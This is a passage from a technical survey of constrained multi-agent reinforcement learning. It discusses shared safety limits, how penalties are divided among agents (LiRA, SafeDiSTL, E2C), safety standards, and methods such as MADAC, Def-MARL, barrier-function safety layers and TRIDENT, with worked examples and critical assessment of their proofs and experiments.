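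Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, give a short proof of uniqueness under stronger conditions. Let θ stand for all the agents' policies together, and let wᵢ be the fixed weight on agent i's multiplier. Define F(θ) as the list of the gradients −∇ᵢJᵢ(θ)/wᵢ, one for each agent. In a convex game, a normalised equilibrium θ* satisfies

⟨F(θ*), θ − θ*⟩ ≥ 0 for every feasible θ,

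where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Suppose there were two such equilibria, θ* and ϑ*. Applying the condition at each one, in the direction of the other, and adding the results gives

⟨F(θ*) − F(ϑ*), θ* − ϑ*⟩ ≤ 0.

The proof assumes that F is strongly monotone, so this product is positive whenever the two points differ. Roughly, an agent's gain from moving further in one direction must fall quickly enough as it moves, even allowing for what the others do. The two equilibria must therefore be the same.

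The proof needs convexity because it moves in a straight line from one equilibrium towards the other, and that line must stay within the limit. Strong monotonicity matters too. In the example with p + q ≤ 1.1, the robots' rewards are linear, so F is constant and not strongly monotone. The equilibrium is still unique if the robots have equal multipliers, but if A's multiplier is twice B's, every feasible point on the line p + q = 1.1 is a normalised equilibrium.

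### Learning who should give way

Rosen's method does not specify which ratio to choose. Cao and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns it, called Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA). They begin with an example in which two delivery robots meet at a narrow corridor, one of them carrying an urgent package. If both face the same penalty, both may wait, although it would be better for the robot without the urgent package to yield.

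LiRA gives agent i a share ρᵢ of the penalty for the shared constraint. The shares are non-negative and add up to 1. With N agents and a common multiplier λ, agent i learns from the reward

rᵢ − N λ ρᵢ c.

Because of the factor N, equal shares give every agent the usual penalty λc. With two agents and λ = 3, for instance, equal shares penalize each agent by 3 per unit of cost, while shares of 0.8 and 0.2 penalize them by 4.8 and 1.2. The multiplier still rises or falls with the total cost, so the shares change how the penalty is divided among the agents without changing the budget.

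Giving each agent a separate multiplier does not achieve the same thing, because if the multipliers start equal and all respond to the same total cost, they stay equal.

The first theorem in *Who Bears the Burden?* concerns convex games with individual rewards and shared constraints. Under its assumptions, each set of positive shares selects exactly one normalised equilibrium. As the shares change, this equilibrium moves smoothly, and every active constraint (one whose cost equals its budget) stays active. Welfare can therefore change while the costs of the active constraints stay the same.

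In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, two agents each want 1 unit of a resource, but their total use may not exceed 1. Each agent's loss is half the square of its shortfall. At equilibrium, agent i gives up exactly ρᵢ units, so total use is 1 however the reduction is shared. Equal shares (ρ₁ = ρ₂ = 0.5) leave each agent with 0.5 units and give a combined loss of 0.25. Shares of ρ₁ = 0.8 and ρ₂ = 0.2 leave the agents with 0.2 and 0.8 units and give a combined loss of 0.34. Equal shares are best here because the agents are alike and their losses count equally. If agent 1's losses counted three times as much, its best share would be ρ₁ = 0.25.

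With several constraints, dividing the penalty between agents differently for each one can raise welfare. In another of the paper's examples, one agent's use of a resource can help or harm the other. The best welfare is −0.5 when each agent's share is the same for both constraints, but it rises to −0.375 when one agent bears three-quarters of the penalty for one constraint and a quarter for the other.

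**Learning the shares during training.** Agents in training are not at an equilibrium, so LiRA judges a set of shares by the welfare that it produces after a few more updates. Each cycle goes as follows:

1. Save the complete state of training, including the policies, critics and multiplier.
2. Start M independent copies from this point. Train each for q updates with the current shares, collecting new data before each update.
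3. Run new episodes to measure each copy's welfare from the agents' original rewards, without penalties.
4. Estimate how a small change in the shares would have changed that welfare, and adjust the shares in the direction that raises it.
5. Discard the copies, return to the saved state and train the real agents for u updates with the new shares.

The paper's second theorem supplies the gradient for step 4. If φ denotes the parameters that determine the shares, and W is welfare after q updates, the gradient is

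E[dW/dφ] + E[W × (s₀ + … + s_{q−1})].

The first term captures how the shares change the updates when the data stay fixed. The second accounts for how different policies would have collected different data. Each sₜ measures how a change in φ would have altered the log-probability of the batch collected at update t. Shares can't affect the first batch, because the agents collect it before any update. A lookahead of two updates is therefore the shortest that includes both effects.

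This theorem doesn't require a convex game, but it gives only the direction in which expected welfare rises. It doesn't guarantee that following noisy estimates of that direction will improve welfare. In the building-control experiment, Cao and colleagues also used an approximation that leaves out some derivatives and holds the multiplier fixed during the lookahead.

LiRA keeps the agents' individual objectives, but it is not independent learning, because it needs a coordinator that has access to every agent's rewards and can run copies of all the learners. The coordinator also sets how much each agent's reward counts towards welfare. In the experiments, all rewards counted equally.

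### What LiRA achieved

Cao and colleagues tested LiRA on four simulated tasks. In CityLearn, three buildings try to keep their occupants comfortable while limiting how far their combined electricity demand exceeds a cap. In MABIM, 400 agents each manage the stock of one product, with limits on rejected orders along two supply links. In Harvest, seven agents collect a common resource. In MetaDrive, four cars share a limit on safety events.

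The table gives means and standard deviations across training runs, with six runs per method in MetaDrive and three in the other tasks. Welfare is the sum of the agents' returns.

| Task | Measure | Budget | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityLearn | Welfare (thousands) | | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
| | Excess demand (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
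| MABIM | Welfare (millions) | | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| | Rejections, link 1 (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.56 ± 0.23 | 21.30 ± 0.18 |
| | Rejections, link 2 (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 ± 2.31 | 27.54 ± 2.21 | 28.68 ± 0.90 |
| Harvest | Welfare | | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
| | Shared cost | 68.00 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 33.38 ± 5.18 | 36.82 ± 2.40 |
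| MetaDrive | Welfare | | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
| | Safety events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 1.337 ± 1.466 | 0.890 ± 0.407 |

LiRA had the highest average welfare in every task. Its advantage over equal shares ranged from less than 1 per cent in MABIM to 29 per cent in MetaDrive. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because there were few runs and they varied widely.

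The safety results are mixed. In MABIM, all three methods exceeded the budget on the first link, LiRA by the least. In CityLearn, LiRA's average cost was 0.03 kWh below the budget, with a standard deviation of 7.48, so at least one of its three runs must have exceeded the budget. The same is true of the runs with equal shares.

The mechanism in the first theorem also does not explain all the gains. In Harvest, the cost was only about half the budget. At an equilibrium with that much slack, the multiplier would be zero and the shares would make no difference, so LiRA's higher welfare there must come from its effect on the course of training.

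The detailed results from one CityLearn run also suggest this. With equal shares, buildings 1 and 2 were often too cold, and building 3 was often too warm. LiRA gave them shares of 0.395, 0.387 and 0.218. All three then used less electricity. The comfort reward rose by 4,430 for building 1 and by 480 for building 2, and fell by 30 for building 3. But building 1 had been below its comfort range for 314 of 719 steps, so it could have raised its own reward by cooling less, even with no penalty for electricity. The larger penalty helped to correct a poor policy rather than divide a necessary sacrifice more efficiently.

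LiRA was also sensitive to its settings in CityLearn. The main results use M = 8 copies, q = 2 lookahead updates and a step size of 0.05 for the shares. Cao and colleagues tried six other settings on the same three training seeds, changing one number at a time. Average cost exceeded the budget in all six, and in three of them welfare was lower than with equal shares. Looking further ahead reduced welfare, to −18.13 thousand with q = 3 and −19.03 thousand with q = 4. The main setting also adds a good deal of computation, since the copies make 16 updates for every 10 that the real agents keep.

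Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the convexity assumptions do not hold for the neural networks in these experiments. The assumptions also fail in many much simpler games because, as Jordan and colleagues point out, expected reward and cost are generally non-convex functions of the agents' policies, even with finitely many states and actions.

In the corridor game, both corner equilibria and an intermediate one remain if A's share of the penalty is between about 17 and 95 per cent. At the intermediate equilibrium, raising A's share from 50 to 80 per cent increases p, A's probability of entering, from 0.224 to 0.447, which is the opposite of the intended effect. This happens because A is indifferent only if its multiplier times q equals 4, so a higher multiplier for A requires a lower q, which allows a higher p. With shares outside the 17 to 95 per cent range, only one equilibrium remains.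 If A bears less than a sixth of the penalty, it is (1, 0.1), which is the best outcome for welfare.

### One limit for the team, or one for each agent

A designer can avoid the question of shares by giving each agent its own limit. In the corridor, caps of 1 on p and 0.1 on q guarantee that the robots stay within the shared limit. Each robot can comply regardless of what the other does, and in the only equilibrium both go up to their caps. But the designer has to know which caps to choose. Equal caps of 0.316 are just as safe, but they reduce welfare from 4.2 to 1.90.

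Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, argue for setting safety limits for the team as a whole. They study cooperative agents with a common reward, where a collision between two agents can make the whole team fail. They consider this a team failure, so they see little sense in giving each agent a separate collision limit.

They bound how much a team's expected cost can rise when agents change their policies. The bound adds the direct effect of agent i's change to a penalty for how far every agent's policy has moved. When only agent i changes, this is the standard bound for a single learner. As printed, however, it can fail when other agents change too, because it leaves out the direct effects of their changes. Suppose there is one state, γ = 0.9, and only agent 2's actions affect the cost, with one action costing 1 and the other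 costing nothing. If agent 2 chooses the costly action on 51 per cent of steps instead of 50 per cent, the team's discounted cost rises by 0.1. The bound for agent 1, which has not changed its policy, allows a rise of only 0.036.

The experimental case for team limits is stronger. Aydeniz and colleagues built the E2C algorithm on MAPPO with Lagrange multipliers, and compared a team limit with individual limits that divided the same budget equally. In a task where 6 to 10 rovers had to observe points of interest together without colliding, both versions earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO, with roughly half the constraint cost. The team version did better as the number of rovers grew. In two of three smaller tasks with an opponent, team and individual limits did not differ significantly. A shorter version of the work, *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini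 and colleagues, 2025), reports that the team version did better in one of two tasks.

Part of that advantage may come from how the comparison divides the budget. If the team's cost is the sum of its members' costs, any joint policy that respects the individual limits also respects the team limit. The team limit also allows joint policies in which one rover uses most of the budget and the others use very little. When all agents have the same reward, these extra policies can raise the best achievable return but can't lower it. They can also add worse equilibria if agents have individual rewards, as in the corridor.

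The other part of E2C encourages exploration, because agents that try to avoid costs may stop exploring before they discover how to cooperate. E2C gives an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar observations. Many algorithms instead give a bonus for random actions, which can be dangerous. In the rover task, E2C's bonus is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has already seen a similar observation in that episode. In tasks with more complex observations, the bonus grows with the distance to the nearest earlier observations.

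Aydeniz and colleagues compared the two kinds of bonus in agents with individual limits and a shared reward. With six rovers and a tight cost limit, agents with a bonus for random actions performed worst. They kept breaking the limit, so their multipliers kept growing. Agents with no bonus had slightly lower costs than E2C agents but earned much less reward.

### Splitting the cost without splitting the limit

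*SafeDiSTL* sets one limit on the team's cost but gives each agent its own part of that cost to learn from. In its main example, three robots carry a large package around an obstacle. If the package hits the obstacle, penalising all three robots equally may discourage them from pushing and leave them stuck. It would be more useful to change the behaviour of the robot best placed to steer the package away.

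The method first scores each episode by its worst violation, such as the deepest overlap between the package and an obstacle. Whenever the violation exceeds the worst so far, the method records the excess as a cost. If the overlap goes from 0 to 2 centimetres, back to 1 and then up to 3, the recorded costs are 2, 0 and 1, which add up to the maximum of 3.

Next, it uses derivatives through the simulated physics to calculate how much a small change in each agent's action at that moment would have changed the episode's worst violation. Each agent's weight is its share of the total influence. Suppose the influences of three robots are 6, 3 and 1. A new cost of 2 then becomes individual costs of 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6, which average 2. The agents learn from these individual costs, while the common multiplier still responds to the original cost.

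*SafeDiSTL* reports results from six training runs per method. In the package task with one obstacle, its robots reached the goal without a collision in 35.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 7.0 per cent for MAPPO with Lagrange multipliers. With three obstacles, the figures were 3.5 and 2.2 per cent. In a traffic task, six agents controlled the number of vehicles entering a central area. Agents trained with SafeDiSTL completed 71.4 per cent as many trips as agents trained without constraints. Two constrained baselines completed 47.6 and 42.5 per cent as many, with similarly few violations.

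These comparisons don't isolate the effect of splitting the cost, because the baselines received a cost for every step with a violation, whereas *SafeDiSTL* records a cost only when the violation reaches a new maximum. The method also needs derivatives of the environment's dynamics, or many extra simulations to approximate them, so it isn't model-free in the usual sense. It measures only the size of an agent's influence, so a robot that pushes the package away from the obstacle can receive the same cost as one that pushes towards it.

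Individual objectives create a more basic difficulty, because the way the charge is split then helps determine which agent gives way, as well as helping the agents learn. The agent with the most influence may not be the one that should give way. The robots carrying the package avoid this difficulty because they share a reward, so none of them loses out by receiving a larger part of the charge.

A similar rule in the corridor would favour whichever robot already enters more often. At (0.1, 1), A enters with probability 0.1 and B always enters, so a small change in p alters the probability of a meeting ten times as much as the same change in q. The rule would therefore assign ten-elevenths of the charge to A. The robots would remain at an equilibrium with a welfare of 2.4, although the same limit allows 4.2.

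## What it means for the agents to be safe

The corridor limit in the previous section allows two robots to meet with probability 0.1. That may be acceptable if a meeting delays them by a few seconds, but not if it wrecks one of them. The inequality C(π) ≤ d looks the same in both cases, because it restricts only the average cost.

### Four standards

Let X be the total cost of one episode. An expected-cost limit requires E[X] ≤ d. A tail-risk limit applies the budget to the worst episodes instead. Its usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of X over the worst fraction α of episodes. CVaR is also the smallest value that

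q + E[max(0, X − q)] / α

takes over all thresholds q, so an algorithm can estimate it from ordinary averages. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, credit Chow and colleagues with learning algorithms for a single agent under such a limit. WCMASAC, a maximum-entropy algorithm, extends the idea to several agents.

A step-wise limit forbids violations at any time step. Safety during training means that the agents meet one of these standards while learning, as well as afterwards.

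Suppose that every violation has a positive cost and the budget is 2. One policy costs 1 in every episode, and another costs 10 in a tenth of episodes and nothing in the rest:

| Standard | Requirement | Cost of 1 every time | Cost of 10 one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[X] ≤ 2 | 1, passes | 1, passes |
| Tail risk, worst tenth | CVaR ≤ 2 | 1, passes | 10, fails |
| No violation at any step | X = 0 | fails | fails |

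For the same cost and budget, a policy that never violates the limit also passes the tail-risk test, and one that passes the tail-risk test also passes the expected-cost test. If the budget is zero and the cost is never negative, all three tests are equivalent, because such a cost can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. Safety during training can't be ranked against these tests, because agents that stay within an expected-cost budget at every update may still crash occasionally, and agents that never crash after training may have crashed thousands of times during it.

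With several agents, it also matters whether the safety standard applies to each agent or to the whole group. If each of twenty agents fails in 1 per cent of episodes, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Bringing that down to 1 per cent would require each agent to fail in only about 0.05 per cent of episodes. With the same 1 per cent constraint on each agent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 per cent if the failures always coincide, as in a pile-up, and 20 per cent if they never do.

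### Allowed now, doomed later

A step-wise limit is hard to enforce because a state can satisfy it and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose two robots drive towards each other in a warehouse aisle, each at 3 metres per step, and must keep at least 1 metre apart. Each can reduce its speed by 1 metre per step before every move. If both brake as hard as they can, each covers 2 metres, then 1, then stops. Together they cover 6 metres, so they need a gap of at least 7 metres to stop 1 metre apart. If the gap is only 5 metres, they are still within the limit but can no longer avoid a collision.

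Control engineers handle this with controlled invariant sets. A set of states is controlled invariant if some joint policy keeps the system inside it forever. If every state in the set also satisfies the limit, agents that start inside can stay safe. In the aisle, the largest such set excludes the 5-metre gap at full speed, so to stay safe, the agents must avoid that state as if it were a violation.

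Li and Azizan find such sets by learning. Let h(s) be the safety margin in state s, which is negative when the state violates the limit. In the aisle, h is the gap minus 1. They define the safety value of a joint policy as

V_h(s) = inf over t ≥ 0 of γ_hᵗ⁺¹ h(sₜ), starting from s₀ = s,

where γ_h is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The infimum picks out the worst discounted margin along the whole trajectory, so V_h(s) is at least zero exactly when the policy never violates the limit from s onwards. With γ_h = 0.9, a 5-metre gap and both robots braking, the margins are 4, 0 and then −2, and the safety value is 0.729 × (−2), or about −1.46. The safety value has its own version of the Bellman equation,

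V_h(s) = γ_h min{h(s), V_h(s′)},

with a minimum in place of the usual sum. An agent can therefore learn it from observed transitions, much as it learns a Q-function.

### Two policies for each agent

In Li and Azizan's method, every agent has a safety policy, which ignores reward, and a task policy, which pursues reward where it is safe to do so. All agents share one reward. The method alternates between the two kinds of policy:

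1. Compute the safety value of the current joint safety policy.
2. Let the agents take turns, in random order, to improve their safety policies. In each state, an agent picks the action that leads to the highest safety value, given the latest policies of the others.
3. Mark every state whose safety value is at least zero as safe. In all other states, copy the safety policies into the task policies.
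4. In the safe states, let the agents take turns again. Each picks the action with the highest expected return among those that keep the next state in the safe set, given what the others currently do.

Taking turns saves much computation. For ten agents with five actions each, a round of improvement in one state compares only 50 actions instead of every joint action. Taking turns also ensures that every agent has a safe action. The safe set never shrinks, so the previous joint action remains safe. When an agent's turn comes, the agents before it have made only changes that were safe given its old action, so it can always keep that action.

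In a small finite game, one could learn the whole safe set before starting on the task. Li and Azizan advise against this with neural networks, because the safety values would be learned from states that the safety policies visited, and the task policies would visit other states.

Their main theorem states that this procedure converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the common return by changing only its own policy while keeping the team in the safe set. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and exact values at every step. The proof depends on the common reward. Each turn either raises the team's return or leaves it unchanged, and since the return is bounded, it must converge. If the agents had individual rewards, one agent's improvement could lower another's return, and the proof would fail.

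Even when agents share a reward, the equilibrium they reach may not be the best or safest available. Suppose a cart has stalled on a railway track and two robots can move it only by pushing together. Neither gains anything by pushing alone, so both may stay idle, and the method will then mark the state as unsafe even though they could clear the track together. Which states it mislabels this way depends on the initial policies and the order of the turns.

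The theorem extends to random transitions if the agents treat every next state with a positive probability as one that will occur. This guarantee is very strong, but there may be no safe states for it to apply to. If wind could push a drone any distance, however improbably, no state would count as safe, even one far from any obstacle.

The practical algorithm, multi-agent dual actor-critic (MADAC), replaces the exact values with neural networks and builds on a multi-agent form of soft actor-critic. It can't list the safe actions in a continuous space, so it enforces safety with a multiplier for each agent. Li and Azizan acknowledge that the convergence guarantee doesn't generally extend to MADAC.

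The definition of the safety value also makes safe states hard to recognise. If a trajectory is safe and its margins are bounded, the factor γ_hᵗ⁺¹ shrinks them towards zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly zero. A network that estimates this value even slightly too low will classify a safe state as unsafe. Other versions of the definition add a term, (1 − γ_h) h(s), which gives states with a positive margin a positive value. Li and Azizan leave it out for simplicity and say that their method extends to those versions.

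The tests of MADAC used three simulated robots, with each robot's joints divided among two to four agents. One robot, for example, had to run as fast as possible without tilting its body by more than 0.3 radians or exceeding a speed of 2.5. Over five training runs per task, MADAC earned more reward than MACPO and a version of MAPPO with multipliers, with equal or fewer violations by the end of training. In the tasks with a four-legged robot, it earned about as much reward as an unconstrained algorithm. Early in training, though, MADAC violated the limits on the running robot more than MACPO did, because it learned to run fast before it learned to stay under the speed limit. These tests also provide little evidence about conflicting interests, since the agents controlled parts of the same body.

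### When the budget is zero

A designer who wants no violations could keep the expected-cost framework and set the budget to zero. In theory this is the same standard, but the usual update rule can then raise the multiplier and never lower it, because the measured cost is never below zero. In the delivery example, one fast trip would raise the multiplier by 0.004 × 40 = 0.16. That does no harm there, because the vehicle then prefers the slow route and stays on it. But a neural-network policy that explores will still break the limit occasionally, and each violation raises the multiplier further. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, point out that the policy's gradient grows in proportion to the multiplier, which makes training unstable. MADAC's multipliers have the same flaw in principle, because they fall only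 when the estimated safety value is positive, and the exact value is never positive.

Zhang and colleagues avoid multipliers by rewriting the problem in what mathematicians call its epigraph form. Their agents share one loss L(π), the negative of a common reward. Choose a target z for the loss, and let v(π) be the worst violation at any step, with a negative value if the agents always keep some margin. For each z, the agents look for the policy that minimises

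max{v(π), L(π) − z}.

If the minimum is zero or less, some policy is safe and also meets the target. The solution to the original problem is the policy for the smallest such z. Suppose there are only three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Loss | Worst violation | Maximum at z = 4 | Maximum at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful | 5 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Timid | 8 | −0.4 | 4 | 3 |

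A target of z = 4 can't be met, because the lowest maximum any policy can reach is 0.5. At z = 5, the careful policy brings the maximum down to zero, so that policy is the solution. A large z does not produce a large gradient, because z is only subtracted from the loss.

The resulting algorithm, Def-MARL, trains one set of policies for many targets by giving each policy the target z as an extra input. After each step, z falls by the loss the team incurred, so a loss of 0.3 lowers z by 0.3 for the next step. After training, each agent searches for the smallest z at which it predicts that it won't violate its constraints. In theory, the connected agents then adopt the largest of these values, but in the experiments, agents that each used their own value did about as well as agents that communicated.

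The simulations covered eight tasks, with three training runs per method. Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious alternatives, and its losses were close to those of the least cautious. The main baseline is a multiplier method, but the step size for the multiplier in its published code is only 10⁻⁷, so the multiplier hardly moves from its starting value. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried two starting values, in effect two fixed penalties. The lower one led to frequent violations and the higher one to large losses. A version with a much larger step size is a better test of their argument about instability, and its training was more erratic than Def-MARL's.

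Def-MARL's high safety rates depend partly on a safety buffer. In a task where three agents had to form a line, 93.4 per cent of agents stayed safe without a buffer, when they aimed for a predicted violation of no more than zero. With the largest buffer tested, all of them stayed safe, but the average loss rose from 0.102 to 0.127. The theory doesn't require a buffer, but it assumes exact minimisation, which neural networks don't achieve.

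The safety rate is the share of agents that stay safe for a whole episode, so it can look reassuring in a large group even when someone usually fails. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with 8 agents and then tested them with up to 512, at the same density. The last two columns follow from the rates that they measured:

| Agents | Share that stayed safe | Unsafe agents per episode | Chance that all are safe, if independent |
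|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.8% | 0.06 | 94% |
| 128 | 99.6% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 512 | 99.5% | 2.6 | 8% |

Def-MARL was also tested on small quadcopters. In one task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. Def-MARL succeeded from all 16 starting positions. Model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with a known model of the drones, never succeeded when a central planner had to assign the drones to goals, but succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time when the goals were assigned in advance. A decentralised planner with assigned goals succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time. Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine trials with seven drones. In another task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view. Def-MARL lost sight of it for 85.5 time steps on average, compared with 206 for the central planner and 251 for the decentralised one.

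These are impressive results for learned policies on real hardware, although 16 successes in 16 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues did not flight-test any other learning algorithm, and their framework leaves out disturbances and communication delays.

### Correcting actions before they happen

MADAC and Def-MARL learn from experience what is dangerous. A safety layer, also called a shield or safety filter, checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The designer builds it before learning begins, so it can protect the agents from the first training step.

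Many safety layers use a control barrier function. This is a function b(s) that is at least zero in the safe states and for which the agent can always find an action that satisfies

db/dt ≥ −α(b),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When b reaches zero, the condition stops it from falling any further, so an agent that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Suppose a robot approaches a shelf and b is the distance left, in metres. If the robot sets its speed u directly and α(b) = 0.5b, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5b. The robot may travel at 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres away but only at 0.5 when it is 1 metre away.

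The safety layer needs the equations of motion to check this condition, because they determine how an action changes b. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) uses equations of the form ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a, with f and g known. A high-level policy chooses a skill for each vehicle, such as a manoeuvre. The vehicle then finds its next action by solving a small optimisation problem that includes the barrier conditions and whose parameters are adjusted by learning. The vehicles cooperate to reduce a common cost.

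Ahmad and colleagues claim that their method guarantees safety both during and after training. Their theorem assumes that the vehicles start in a safe state and satisfy the barrier conditions from then on. A vehicle can do that only if its optimisation problem always has a solution within the limits of its brakes and steering. The condition as printed also contains only the vehicle's own action, although the distance between two vehicles depends on both. Suppose the robots in the aisle are 5 metres apart and each needs 3 metres to stop. A robot that treats the other as stationary expects to stop with 2 metres to spare, but if both do this they will collide, because together they need 6 metres. A valid guarantee needs some agreement or assumption about how the other agent will move. In their driving simulations, Ahmad and colleagues report success and safety rates of at least 95 per cent,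 which is high but short of what a guarantee would imply.

A method that includes a safety layer may be only partly model-free. In HMARL-CBF, the policies learn with standard model-free algorithms, but the layer that keeps the vehicles safe relies on a model. MADAC and Def-MARL fit the description "model-free" better because they estimate safety from sampled transitions.

A safety layer can also change the game the agents play. Zhang and colleagues warn that its objective may differ from that of the policy it corrects, and that this can cause deadlocks, such as two robots that stand still forever because each gives way to the other. When agents have individual objectives, a safety layer could also reward aggression. In the earlier merging example, a driver who pushes ahead risks less if a safety layer forces the other car to brake.

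### Limits on violations during training

In *TRIDENT*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2026) try to control violations during training without a safety layer. Their agents share a reward and combine discrete choices with continuous ones. For example, a drone that relays data chooses a server, a speed and a direction. The agents update one at a time. If the expected cost is within budget, an agent looks for a small policy change that raises the return and keeps the estimated cost within budget. If the expected cost is over budget, the agent ignores the reward and changes its policy to lower the cost.

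The central claim is a bound on the total excess cost over K updates:

sum over t = 1, …, K of max(0, C(πₜ) − d) ≤ constant × √K.

If the constant were 1, the total excess could reach 10 after 100 updates and 100 after 10,000, while the average excess per update fell from 0.1 to 0.01. The agents could exceed the budget at every update and still satisfy the bound. Because C(πₜ) is an expected cost, the bound does not limit the cost of the worst episode or the worst time step. The introduction to *TRIDENT* calls for agents to respect cost thresholds at every update, which suggests a much stronger guarantee.

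The bound assumes that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget, and its proof has several weak points:

- **Size of the updates.** The proof limits how far a policy may move in one update and makes this limit smaller for longer training runs. With a fixed limit, the same argument gives a bound proportional to K. The experiments use a fixed limit of 0.01.
- **Recovery from violations.** The proof assumes that each cost-reducing step removes a fixed fraction of the excess. Meng and colleagues take this from a condition on successive states within an episode, but they need it for successive policies during training, and they don't show that one implies the other.
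- **Bias from discrete choices.** To learn discrete choices by gradient steps, the algorithm replaces them with smooth approximations controlled by a parameter τ. The theorem claims an error of order τ², but the algebra in the proof leaves a term of order τ. The bound could survive this if τ kept shrinking towards zero, but in the experiments it stops at 0.1.

*TRIDENT* also needs a closed-form physical model, which it uses to estimate the return, so it isn't fully model-free either.

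The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. In a simulated task with four drones, TRIDENT broke the energy limit at a rate of 0.8 per cent and the coverage limit at 0.6 per cent, compared with 3.1 and 2.8 per cent for MACPO. It also earned more reward than any other method tested. In a task where eight vehicles crossed a junction, TRIDENT had no collisions during training. A method with a shield also had none, but earned about a sixth less reward. Meng and colleagues then removed parts of the algorithm one at a time in the drone task. The sum of the two violation rates rose from 1.4 to 7.5 per cent without the limit on the size of updates, and to 3.9 per cent without the cost-reducing steps.

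## Learning under constraints with multipliers

The multiplier method for a single agent carries over to several agents almost unchanged. Each agent subtracts priced costs from its own reward and improves its policy with whatever algorithm it would use without constraints. With individual constraints, each agent can have its own multiplier:

```
λᵢ ← 0 for every agent i
repeat
    run the current joint policy for a batch of episodes
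    for every agent i
        Ĉᵢ ← average discounted cost of agent i in the batch
        improve πᵢ for the reward rᵢ − λᵢ cᵢ
        λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (Ĉᵢ − dᵢ))
```

With a shared constraint, one multiplier serves everyone:

```
λ ← 0
repeat
    run the current joint policy for a batch of episodes
    Ĉ ← average discounted joint cost in the batch
    for every agent i
        improve πᵢ for the reward rᵢ − λ c
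    λ ← max(0, λ + η (Ĉ − d))
```

The first scheme penalizes each agent only for its own cost. This causes problems when another agent controls that cost, as when robot A parks in front of B's charger. If A parks there on every shift, B's average cost is 1 against a budget of 0.1. With η = 0.1, B's multiplier rises by 0.09 at every update. It never stops rising, because B can't lower the cost and A, which could, isn't penalized for it.

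One remedy is to subtract every agent's cost, weighted by its multiplier, from each agent's reward, so that agent i learns from rᵢ − λ₁c₁ − … − λₙcₙ. Alatur and colleagues show that if the original game is a Markov potential game, the modified game is also one for any fixed multipliers, and its potential is the original potential minus the weighted costs. The agents can therefore use the independent gradient methods that work without constraints. If each agent is penalized only for its own cost, the modified game generally has no potential, even when the original game had one.

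So each round of learning can be sound. What remains is whether the prices lead to a joint policy that satisfies the constraints.

### The duality gap

For a single agent, a right multiplier exists because the problem is a linear program in the frequencies with which the agent visits each state and action. The set of achievable frequencies is convex, so for any two policies, some policy achieves the frequencies halfway between theirs.

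This convexity no longer holds when two agents randomise independently. For example, under an equal mixture of the joint policies "both act" and "neither acts", the agents act together half the time and never act alone. But if each agent independently acts with probability 0.5, exactly one of them acts half the time. No pair of independent policies can produce the equal mixture.

Suppose two agents share a reward of 2 if both act, incur a joint cost of 1 if either acts, and have an expected-cost budget of 0.5. If they act independently with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is 2pq and the expected cost is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The highest expected reward within the budget is about 0.17, at p = q = 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293.

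To find the dual value, take the Lagrangian

2pq − λ [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) − 0.5],

maximise it over p and q for each price λ, and then choose the price that makes this maximum smallest. For fixed q the Lagrangian is a straight line in p, and the same holds with the roles reversed, so a maximum always lies at a corner. "Both act" gives 2 − 0.5λ, "neither acts" gives 0.5λ, and acting alone gives −0.5λ. The larger of these is smallest at λ = 2, where it equals 1.

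| Joint behaviour | Reward | Cost | Lagrangian at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One acts alone | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both act | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Each acts with probability 0.293 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Both follow one coin | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The dual value is nearly six times the highest reward independent agents can earn within the budget. At λ = 2, two policies maximize the Lagrangian, one of which exceeds the budget while the other earns no reward. No other value of λ leads the agents to the best policy within the budget. That policy uses exactly the budget, so its Lagrangian is 0.17 for every λ, and for every λ some other policy has a Lagrangian of at least 1.

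Agents that learn separately can do even worse. If one agent is sure to act, the other adds nothing to the cost by acting too, and the pair earns a reward of 2. "Both act" is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the penalized game, however large the multiplier. Agents that start there will stay there and keep exceeding the budget, while the multiplier grows without limit.

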